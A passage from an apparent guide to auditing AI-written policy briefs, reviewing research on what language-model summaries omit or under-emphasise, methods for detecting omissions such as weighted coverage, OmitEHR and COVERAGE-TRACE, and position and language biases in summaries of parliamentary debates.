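The results differed by document type. On the trial abstracts, the physicians agreed with one another at 0.46, while the models' summaries matched them at 0.25, slightly worse than random. On the meeting transcripts, which most resemble a hearing, four of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, against 0.16 for random selection. Those four matched the experts almost as well as the experts matched each other, but the average for all the models tested on meetings was 0.31, and there were only ten questions to rank. Trienes and colleagues also caution that the experts rated what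 they perceive as important, which may differ from what they would put in a summary.

Some of their examples, all on a scale from 1 to 5, show what the models kept and dropped:

| Question | Models' summaries | Models' stated rating | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: what is the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: what significant statistical results are there? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: how did the treated and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
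| Trials: what implications or recommendations follow? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: what limitations does the study note? | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

In the trial examples, the summaries kept the recommendations and cut back the comparisons that would let a reader judge them. The physicians wanted the opposite, and one explained that drawing implications was the reader's job. A minister may want recommendations more than a physician does, but a summary that keeps the conclusion and drops the evidence is still a clear case of uncertainty absorption.

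The stated ratings were often closer to the experts than the summaries were. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the experts was 0.53 for its stated priorities and 0.25 for its summaries. Asking a model what it prioritised is therefore a poor check, because a sensible answer is compatible with a summary that follows other priorities. (The researchers asked for ratings of questions in general. They did not ask for an account of a summary that the model had just written, which might turn out better or worse.)

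They advise telling the model explicitly what matters. An office can also use its reference list for this, by putting it in the prompt. But anything missing from the list will then probably be missing from the brief, and checking the brief against the same list will not reveal the omission.

A second model offers less protection against omissions than a second person might. Trienes and colleagues found that models from the same family did not consistently agree with each other more than with models from other families. Newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used as a common reference. If two models each omit a certain kind of finding from 30% of briefs, and their omissions are independent, both will omit it from 9% of briefs. If they tend to omit it from the same briefs, both could omit it from up to 30%.

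All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones follow instructions much better. However, the similarity between models seems to persist. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which language models converged on a pattern of importance that differed sharply from older summarising methods.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, tested eight models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3, on 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They asked for answers at several lengths and checked them against 243 arguments for and against that a professional debater had written for an earlier project. No model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments on average, even with a limit of 1,000 words. When space was short, all eight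 were more likely to keep socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments than opposing ones, and they also gave the favoured arguments more room.

The economic result depends on only nine of the questions. More importantly, the models answered from their training, whereas a model writing a summary has a source to follow, so the study doesn't show that briefs lean the same way. It does suggest that switching to another developer's model won't necessarily change the emphasis.

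A more specialised model may be a better choice. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared the climate solutions that models mention before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They found that the range narrowed across model families, and that specialised models can help preserve a broader one. Their prompts asked for ideas, usually in a single sentence, so it is unclear whether the findings apply to summaries.

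### How human summaries compare

Without a model, a busy official would usually write the brief, and would also omit things. A fair judgement of the model therefore compares its briefs with ones written by officials.

In January and February 2024, Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), compared AI and human summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Amazon Web Services produced the AI summaries with Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Five ASIC staff scored both sets without being told that some summaries came from a model. According to Information Age (2024), the human summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the AI summaries scored 35 (47%).

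Many of the assessors' complaints were about emphasis. One summary opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement that was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry, according to comments reprinted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at*. Another failed to bring out a firm's central point, and a third missed much of a submission's material about ASIC, which was one of the things the assessors were looking for.

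The trial's score is now weak evidence about the models that departments use. Llama 2 was not the strongest model even then, and the team spent only one week tuning the model and its prompts. Three of the five assessors also said afterwards that they had suspected the trial involved AI. The trial's design, with blind assessors and human summaries of the same submissions, is still worth copying.

Newer comparisons cover other kinds of text. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and found that the nine models gave more weight to endings than the human writers did. A novel's ending has a special status that the last chapter of a policy report lacks, so this is only weak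 evidence about briefs. But it does show that models from 2026 can still differ from people in what they emphasise.

*Sci2Pol* (2025) is closer to government work, since it compares policy briefs written by models with published expert briefs on the same scientific papers. In one example, about a paper on removing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' brief gave the additional removal as 0.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050, and compared these amounts with what Paris Agreement scenarios require. GPT-4o's brief described a reliance on land-based methods and a lack of new technology, but left out the figures and the comparison. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate a fault, but it matches the pattern in the medical trials, where general conclusions replaced the numbers.

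Human summaries can shift emphasis too, even when hundreds of experts take part. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, produced about 8,000 pages in its latest full assessment. Each of its main reports comes with a Technical Summary and a shorter Summary for Policymakers, whose text member governments approve together with some of the scientists who wrote the report. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) matched claims in the two summaries, and matched claims in the policymakers' summary with coverage in ten American and British news outlets. They had language models score about 114,000 pairs of claims from the six assessments published between 1990 and 2023.

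The policymakers' summaries emphasised the severe end of the technical evidence, and the newspapers did so even more. Both stayed within the ranges the IPCC accepts, so a faithfulness check would find nothing wrong. The shift came mostly from highlighting the higher magnitudes in a range, to a lesser extent from dropping expressions of uncertainty, and hardly at all from selecting worst-case emissions scenarios.

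The effect is modest. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, reports that three different models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and that the policymakers' summaries averaged between 4% and 13% of the maximum upward shift, depending on the assessment, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. All three models' scores showed a shift in the same direction. This agreement is some reassurance, though less than three independent human judges would give if models tend to miss similar things.

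Pielke, a critic of the IPCC, argues that the result refutes an older view that climate scientists understate risks out of professional caution. It doesn't quite refute it, because that view concerns how the IPCC's projections compare with the underlying evidence, while Galiani and colleagues compare one IPCC summary with another. A cautious technical report could easily have a less cautious summary. The lean may not even be a fault, since someone who has to decide the height of a sea wall needs the upper end of the range more than the middle. A reference list built from that person's questions would put the upper end first.

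A model could perhaps write a summary that stayed closer to the middle of each range, but it would lack the authority of the official one. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) argues that the IPCC exists to produce a consensus that is politically legitimate as well as scientifically sound. When governments and scientists approve a summary together, they settle on an account of climate change that delegates in later United Nations negotiations usually don't reopen. A model's summary, however accurate, has no such agreement behind it. An earlier version of the argument, *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025), adds that two officials who ask a chatbot to summarise projections of permafrost melt could get subtly different answers.

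Negotiation introduces its own biases. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' comments on the draft of the IPCC's latest summary on cutting emissions. Governments were more likely to get the changes they asked for when the report's authors included their own nationals.

For a department preparing a climate brief, the Summary for Policymakers is therefore a good guide to what governments have agreed but a weaker guide to where the evidence lies within each range. A checker can take the agreed findings from it and look up the full ranges in the Technical Summary.

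## Finding what was left out

A faithfulness check tests only the statements in a brief, so it cannot show that the minister's brief leaves out the phone masts. A brief that gave only the correct number of days the flood hearing lasted would score 100%.

Studies of medical summaries suggest that omissions are more common than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. The gap was much smaller in another study it cites, of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4, where 47% had omissions and 42% had inventions.

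Company disclosures are closer to policy reports, since they are long and full of detail that matters to only some readers. An analyst at FutureSearch who uses American annual reports to forecast revenues and margins found that model-written summaries emphasised descriptions of the business and its strategy. They didn't reliably include duller facts that mattered more to the forecast, such as regulatory limits with a date attached. That is one user's experience, but *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) also warns that compressing financial documents can alter the investment judgement the source supports.

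*LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, by William Grieser and three colleagues (revised July 2026), examines what AI summaries of company disclosures omit, what they add ("injections"), and how both affect the summaries. According to LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, the study had four models (GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B) summarise the risk sections of annual reports and the transcripts of earnings calls for S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. For anyone who relies on many summaries, random omissions would largely even out over thousands of documents. But if models tend to drop the same kind of risk from every filing, the whole collection will understate that risk.

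### Weighted coverage, step by step

To find an omission, an auditor has to start from the source and work towards the brief:

1. Split the source into atomic claims, with one fact in each. "Alerts reached 96% of phones in dry-weather trials" contains two, the 96% and the dry weather.
2. Give each claim the weight of the finding it belongs to on the reference list. Skim the claims that belong to no finding, in case the list missed something.
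3. Mark each claim as present, partly present or absent in the brief.
4. Add up the weights of the covered claims and divide by the sum of all the weights.

As a formula, weighted coverage is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of claim $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the brief contains the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Some rule has to settle what a partly present claim is worth, and one half is a common-sense choice. The table applies this to three claims from the flood hearing. The second brief is a redraft with an extra line, that masts in two valleys "may see some disruption".

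| Claim | Weight | Minister's brief | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reached 96% of phones in trials | 3 | Present | Present |
| Alerts would cost a third less than the sirens | 2 | Present | Present |
| The masts in two valleys lose power in the storms that flood the valleys | 5 | Absent | Partly present |
| Weighted coverage | 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 7.5/10 = 0.75 |

The minister's brief also said that several witnesses raised technical questions. A claim should count as partly present only if someone who had read only the brief would know roughly what the problem was. A more generous marker might count the line about technical questions as partly covering the masts, but the stricter rule gives better results.

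The score is an average, so a long list of small claims can hide a large gap. If the auditor adds 20 minor claims with a weight of 1 each, and the minister's brief contains all of them, its coverage rises from 0.50 to 25/30, or 0.83, even though it still omits the masts. An office should therefore report the score with a list of every missing claim above a certain weight.

The weights also need written definitions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models grade the importance of facts from medical consultations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with a written rubric. The models and facts also differed between these comparisons, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement. For a policy brief, a weight of 5 might mean that the fact could reverse the decision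 on its own.

### How well models detect omissions

Giving a model the source and the brief and asking whether anything important is missing is quicker than marking every claim by hand, but there is evidence that models do this badly. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and changes to computer code from which about a tenth of the lines had been removed. The models received both the original and the shortened version and were asked for the missing lines. Their answers were scored using F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

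The best model at finding missing text, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 70%, scoring 96% on the number sequences but only 40% on the code, though that was the highest code score of any model. Models were far better at detecting additions. Three models scored about 99.5% at finding stray lines inserted into the poems, but 74%, 33% and 30% at finding lines that had been removed.

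Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. An auditor can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

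These models date from early 2025, and current ones are much stronger. The task was also artificial, because an ordinary file-comparison program would have found every missing line. Such a program is useless for checking a brief, which rewords nearly everything, so the checker has to match meanings. The checker also has to judge importance, because most of what a brief leaves out should be left out.

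Fox and colleagues' August 2026 test is closer to that situation. They built 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single flaw, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. Eight simple checking prompts ranked the flawed note below the complete one 79 to 94% of the time for additions and alterations, but only 50 to 63% of the time for omissions, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' own production checker scored 52% on omissions.

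In real use there is no complete version of the note to compare with, and the results were worse when the model judged single notes. With the best of the scoring prompts, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, it flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Changing the instructions mostly made the model flag more or fewer notes, whether or not anything was missing.

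Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then looked for each one in the note. The auditor follows the same procedure, and it works in both cases because a question such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" gives them something definite to look for. One version, which also graded each fact's importance, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same instructions and more room for reasoning caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

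The list has to be selective. A cruder version extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them, so it flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

Suppose the rates were the same for policy briefs, and 300 of a department's 1,000 briefs omit something serious. The first version would flag about 74 of the 300 and 19 of the other 700, so four in five flags would be correct and worth following up. But 226 of the 907 unflagged briefs would still have a serious omission. That is 25%, compared with 30% before any check, so the absence of a flag would give the department almost no reassurance.

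The main evidence on policy documents is a benchmark by Abdurahaman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Systems had to sort claims about policy reports into six categories, and they chose the right one about half the time. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI* gives more detail, but ChatGPT wrote that account, so its figures need checking against RAND's report. According to that account, the benchmark used 240 claims from 14 reports, which 16 experts validated. A system that retrieved passages scored 48%, one that also used a map of how concepts in the reports relate scored 54%, and one that took in long stretches of text scored 53%. Accuracy rose to between 75 and 80% when the researchers reduced the six categories to two.

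In an example from the same account, a claim listed several effects of stress on teachers and described them all as statistically significant, but the report had not found this for difficulty coping. The expert marked the claim as partly true, while a system marked it as true. A similar mistake in an audit would turn "partly present" into "present". Models may do better with a one-page brief because checking a claim against it is easier than checking against a long report, but a person should still mark the claims with the highest weights.

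RAND's researchers also had models write the claims, but the models struggled to produce complex ones, and experts had to revise the output heavily. In Fox and colleagues' study, by contrast, a model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, counting only the lists that passed a later review. The results probably differ because of the source material. "The patient is allergic to clindamycin" is already an atomic claim, but a policy finding often depends on a condition stated pages earlier.

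### OmitEHR: learning importance from past summaries

Two detectors from 2026 look for omissions without directly asking a model what is missing. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses the short summaries of a patient's stay that doctors write when the patient leaves hospital. Each summary shows which facts from the notes the doctor thought worth keeping.

The researchers studied 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 stays at one large academic hospital. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor's account and labelled it as directly included (5.9%), indirectly related (30.5%) or unrelated (63.5%). A much smaller model then learned to predict from the notes alone which sentences a doctor's account would reflect, directly or indirectly. It used each sentence's wording and position, how often it recurred, and the sentences around it.

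For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A larger model checks whether the AI summary covers each of them. The candidate omissions are

$$O = \text{Top}_{100}(N) \cap \{\, s \in N : \text{coverage}(s) = 0 \,\},$$

where $N$ is the set of sentences in the notes, and a coverage of 0 means that the summary contains nothing related to the sentence. The check takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the larger model. Asking that model to rate every sentence would cost about six times as much, and the difference would grow with the length of the notes.

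Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 patients, without knowing which method had produced them. The comparison method used GPT-5-mini to judge importance.

| Of 250 candidate omissions | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor confirmed it | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Both doctors confirmed it | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |

In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both doctors confirmed, though the doctors disagreed on 70 of the 250 candidate omissions it proposed. The candidates included no decoys, so it is unclear how readily the doctors would have accepted a trivial sentence as an omission. Each candidate also came with a model-written explanation of its background, which may have made it look more important.

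The review measured how many flags were right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Counting those would have meant reading about 580 sentences per patient. As an indication, the top 100 sentences included, on average, 52% of those labelled as worth including. The share of distinct facts included may be higher, since hospital notes contain repetition.

OmitEHR's coverage rule could miss important omissions in a policy brief. It flags a source sentence only if nothing in the summary relates to it. A sentence that adds a value, a date or a method to something the summary mentions counts as indirectly related, so it isn't flagged. If the summary said "Alerts reached 96% of phones in trials", the omission of the dry weather would probably go unflagged. If it said "several witnesses raised technical questions", even the omission of the masts might. A department would have to flag indirectly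 related sentences too, at least for findings with a high weight, and accept more false alarms.

The model would also need thousands of human-written briefs from before language models came into use, each matched to its source documents. A caseworking unit might have them, since its files and summaries follow a pattern. A minister's office has plenty of old submissions, but they cover hundreds of subjects and may include none on flood sirens. The model would also learn the faults of past briefs. If officials regularly left out engineers' doubts, it would rank those doubts as unimportant.

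### COVERAGE-TRACE: changing a fact in the source

The other detector needs no archive. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start from the idea that if a summary contains a fact, changing that fact in the source should make the summary less likely. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text that it did not write. The method gives a model the source and an instruction to write a faithful summary, and then computes the probability of each word of the existing summary. For a summary $S$ of $T$ words and a source $X$, the average log-probability is

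$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The researchers then replace one fact to get an altered source $X'$, keep the summary as it is, and measure the drop:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a drop near zero that it doesn't. In one example, a meeting transcript contains the statement that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. Changing this to two thirds, a half and a third in turn produced an average drop that was 0.081 larger for a summary with "nearly three quarters" than for one with "a large share".

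They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one left out a fact. Each score below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen summary without its fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one with it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the ranges cover the scores from four openly available models.

| Method | Score |
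|---|---|
| Replacing the fact, averaged over up to three replacements | 0.76–0.83 |
| Replacing the fact once | 0.71–0.78 |
| Deleting the fact | 0.73–0.79 |
| Using a replacement meant for another pair | 0.53–0.55 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.49–0.53 |
| Replacing the fact once, minus the effect of harmless rewording | 0.59–0.62 |
| Best of the text-only methods they compared | 0.64 |

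The method clearly responds to the right fact, since unrelated changes had almost no effect, but much of its response is to wording. Most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers subtracted the effect of rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the ranking. This is a serious weakness because a brief for a minister rewords nearly everything. The method did best on quantities (0.89 with one replacement) and less well on reasons for decisions (0.72).

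Long summaries and long sources also make the test harder to use. If changing a fact cuts the probability of one word in the summary from 0.5 to 0.1 and affects nothing else, the average log-probability per word falls by $(\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.1)/20 \approx 0.08$ in a 20-word summary, but by only about 0.005 in a 300-word brief. Random variation could easily hide the smaller drop. The sources in the test were also short, at 3,500 characters, or roughly one page. For a 140-page report, someone would have to cut out the relevant passage and change every mention of the fact in it.

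COVERAGE-TRACE also doesn't identify which facts to test, so it still depends on a reference list. The office would need a model that reveals its word probabilities, though this needn't be the model that wrote the brief. The most plausible use is a narrow one, as a second check on whether a brief really reflects an important figure. Deleting the figure is easier than inventing replacements and worked about as well as a single replacement.

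### A check for a reader with twenty minutes

Someone with only the brief, the source and twenty minutes can do a shortened version of the procedure by hand. Before opening the brief, they spend the first three minutes writing down four or five questions that the decision depends on. For the flood hearing, these might include when the alerts stop working and who would then get no warning.

The reader spends the next ten minutes searching the source for words connected with each question, reading around the best matches, and then turning to the limitations section or the testimony of the best-informed opponent. The reader records each answer as one atomic claim with a page number. In the remaining time, the reader opens the brief, looks for each claim, and asks whoever prepared the brief about any that are missing or vague.

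A reader can get through perhaps ten pages in ten minutes. Ten pages chosen at random out of 140 would include page 97 only about 7% of the time, so finding the engineer's testimony depends almost entirely on the search words. A search for "fail" would miss it because the engineer said the masts "lose power", but a search for "storm" would probably find it. A model can suggest more search words, but it may miss the same things as the model that wrote the brief.

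The check will miss any problem that nobody thought to ask about. It will also miss a complaint that twelve witnesses each made in passing, because no single passage makes it look important. It is unlikely to reveal that the brief has dropped a speaker. Even careful readers overlook many omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted by researchers.

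## Checking what order and position did to the findings

The engineer's testimony about the phone masts is on page 97 of a 140-page report. An auditor who finds it missing from the minister's brief will want to know whether the model left it out because of its content or its position. A position effect occurs when a finding's position in the source changes its chance of being included in the brief, regardless of its content. The model can also change the order of findings within the brief, which can make a finding less prominent without removing it.

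### The neglected middle of long documents

*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of position effects in summaries. It tested six models of the time on ten collections of documents. The models took their wording disproportionately from the first fifth of the source, more so than people did when summarising the same documents. Within the text that fitted into a model's input, the first and last tenths were the best represented. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models seven research abstracts, then replaced the middle five with unrelated ones. Llama-2-13B's scores averaged 98% of their original level, so the middle abstracts had added almost nothing. On sets of five news articles, the figure was 86%.

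Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that summaries also tended to be less faithful to documents in the middle. They rearranged the sources so that the most important documents came first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarise them again. With sets of five research abstracts, faithfulness was lowest (62%) when the important ones were in the middle, against 68% at either end. With sets of 100 documents, faithfulness was lowest (63%) when the important ones came first, against 67% in the middle and 85% at the end.

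Some of the early evidence came from Ravaut and colleagues, who traced summaries back to their sources partly by matching pairs of adjacent words, a crude measure that misses anything the model has reworded. *Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on news summaries whose source sentences professional annotators had marked. On the more heavily reworded of two collections, only 50% of the sentences picked by word matching were right, compared with 78% for a method that compares meaning. Measured by meaning, five older or smaller models drew on the later parts of news articles slightly more than human summarisers did. On government reports, GPT-3.5 selected from the same places as people did, but on scientific papers it overused the beginning and the end.

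Rahimi and colleagues concluded that models mostly respond to how documents are organised, and that position itself has modest effects. Their own swapping experiment leaves room for doubt. They joined two documents, reversed the order, and counted how many sentences of each the summary drew on. For short dialogues, one Llama model used 3.4 sentences from a document when it came first and 2.6, about a quarter fewer, when the same document came second. Other models mostly used more from whichever document came second.

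The evidence from meetings is also mixed. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) tested ten small models on conversations that included American city council meetings. Their measure of position bias was between 1.3 and 1.6 for short conversations but only 0.03 for the longest. They warned against reading this as an improvement, since a poor summary of a long meeting could hide a preference for one part of it. The low score may also reflect the measure itself, which shrinks with length. Control summaries that copied the first 15% of a conversation scored 1.48 when the conversation was short and 0.14 when it was long.

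Current models are much better than earlier ones at finding a passage wherever it appears. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a document containing the answer to a question among 19 others and moved it between five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points across the positions and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 had lost more than 20 points. The DeepSeek models' accuracy varied even less when they reasoned at length before answering.

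A question specifies what to look for, however, while a request for a summary leaves the model to choose. GPT-5.2 would probably find the masts if someone asked about power cuts, but it might still leave them out of a one-page brief. Hicke and colleagues compared summaries of novels and found that models from 2026 gave endings more weight than human summarisers did, which suggests that position can still influence what a model includes. An office with a current model can expect a smaller effect than in 2024, but it would have to test the model on its own documents to know how small.

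### Fifty debates in the European Parliament

The study closest to a hearing is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). It covers 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, before the European Parliament stopped producing official translations of its transcripts. Five models each summarised every debate by four methods, once from the original languages and once from the English translation, for a total of 2,000 summaries.

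The researchers needed a new way to score summaries, because ordinary scores barely change when a summary leaves out a speaker. They show this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that is a waste, and Ringo would rather spend it on pastries. The table gives the scores for four summaries of the debate. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words.

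| Summary | ROUGE-2, whole debate | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both whole-debate scores rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses the views of two of the three speakers. Swapping John and Paul changes few words, and Ringo's wish to spend the money on food still appears in John's.

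The last column comes from the researchers' own method. They give another model, Qwen3, only the summary and the name of one speaker, and it lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person. They then use BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary omits Ringo, there is nothing to reconstruct, so he scores zero and the average falls by a third. If it swaps John and Paul, each reconstruction contains the other man's opinion and matches the original speech poorly.

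The reconstructions seem sound. Three people checked 30 of them and judged 96% to be accurate. When the researchers repeated the reconstruction step with other models, the scores correlated at 0.74 or higher.

The resulting score is less precise. In the table, the fair paraphrase gets 0.56 and the swapped positions get 0.50, so a low score for one speaker could mean that the summary reworded their position or reversed it. Averages over hundreds of speeches are more informative, and a score of zero is clear. The score also treats all speakers as equally important. It can show that a summary neglects people who spoke in the middle, but an auditor still needs weighted coverage to tell whether any of them said something the minister needed to hear.

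### How much the speaking order mattered

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's scores. Let $x$ be a speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, and let $\mu$ be the predicted score, which they call fidelity. For Claude Sonnet 4, when it summarised the whole debate in one pass, the published coefficients give

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = -0.174 - 4.410\,x + 3.311\,x^2.$$

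For a speaker in the middle, $x$ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551. Solving for $\mu$ gives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.551}} \approx 0.17.$$

The same calculation gives 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.22 for the last. The curve is lowest, at 0.16, two thirds of the way through the debate. If the flood hearing followed the same pattern, page 97 would be almost the worst place for the engineer's testimony.

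An average of 0.16 may mean that the summaries cover a few speakers reasonably well and leave out many others. The researchers saw that the two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many mid-debate speakers altogether.

Early speakers may deserve some of their advantage. In the European Parliament, the member responsible for a report and the European Commission usually open the debate, followed by speakers for the party groups, so the early speeches tend to contain more that belongs in a summary. The researchers did not shuffle the speakers, which would have separated the effect of position from that of content. But GPT-5 summarised the same debates, and its scores fell only from 0.50 for the first speaker to 0.42 in the middle and 0.40 at the end, so the content of the debates can't explain all of the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.

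### Telling the model to be fair, and summarising speech by speech

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to treat speakers equally. Cunningham and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers, but it did not significantly change the shape of the curve for any of the five. It seems to have made GPT-5's results worse, since the coefficients imply that scores fell for every speaker, to 0.32 for the first, 0.28 in the middle and 0.24 at the end. Perhaps the model gave each speaker a vaguer line, though the scores can't confirm that. Wan and colleagues had earlier tried telling GPT-4o which part of the source to focus on. That helped somewhat for documents at the beginning or end, but the model often failed to comply when told to focus on the middle.

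Hierarchical summarisation worked better. In the simpler version, the model fills in a form for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations. It then writes the debate summary from the forms. In the two-level version, the model uses the forms to write four summaries, one each for the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches, and then combines them.

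In the two-level version, the right-hand side of the equation for Claude Sonnet 4 becomes $-0.493 - 1.773\,x + 1.299\,x^2$. The table gives the predicted scores for all five models, calculated the same way.

| Model | One pass: first, middle, last | Two levels: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
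| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, scores vary less with speaking position, and the first speaker's score falls. The average over the whole debate rises from about 0.23 to 0.28, so the gains for most speakers outweigh the losses for the opening ones. This is an improvement if important witnesses could appear anywhere in the order, but not if the committee always calls its main expert first. With Claude Haiku 4.5, there is little gain to offset the first speaker's loss. The two smallest models come close to treating speakers equally, but only because every speaker's score is low.

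Without the extra level, the curve did not change significantly for either Claude model. For Phi-4, the coefficients imply 0.17 for the first speaker, 0.08 in the middle and 0.55 at the end, which is far more lopsided than with a single pass. The paper concludes that hierarchical summarisation consistently reduces the effect of speaking order, but its figures support this for all five models only when there are two levels.

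Earlier results were less favourable. Ravaut and colleagues found that summarising in blocks of about 1,500 words improved summaries of scientific papers but seemed to harm those of other kinds of document. Wan and colleagues found that merging separate summaries gave a less faithful result than summarising the whole text in one pass. Cunningham and colleagues credit their better result to the form, which sorts each speech into issues, positions, arguments and proposals, whereas earlier methods divided the text arbitrarily.

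Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness, while Cunningham and colleagues measured something closer to coverage, so the same method could reduce faithfulness and improve coverage. An office that summarises hearings speaker by speaker should therefore check the final statements against the transcript, not just against the forms, because the model may have filled in the forms incorrectly.

### Language and party

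Speakers of languages with less text online scored lower, although speaking order had a stronger effect than language. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in a language as a rough measure of how much text in that language the models were trained on. The gap remained when the models worked from the official English translations, though the researchers had expected it to disappear. One explanation they offer is that the Parliament often translated speeches from smaller languages through a third language, losing some meaning in each translation.

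The gap may also come partly from the measurement. The researchers compared every reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and they acknowledge that the software for comparing meanings across languages has limits for smaller languages. They also had few speeches in those languages. Summarising speech by speech mostly did not narrow the gap. A committee that hears evidence through interpreters should check with extra care how a summary treats those witnesses, though it isn't clear from the study how much of the lower score reflects a worse summary.

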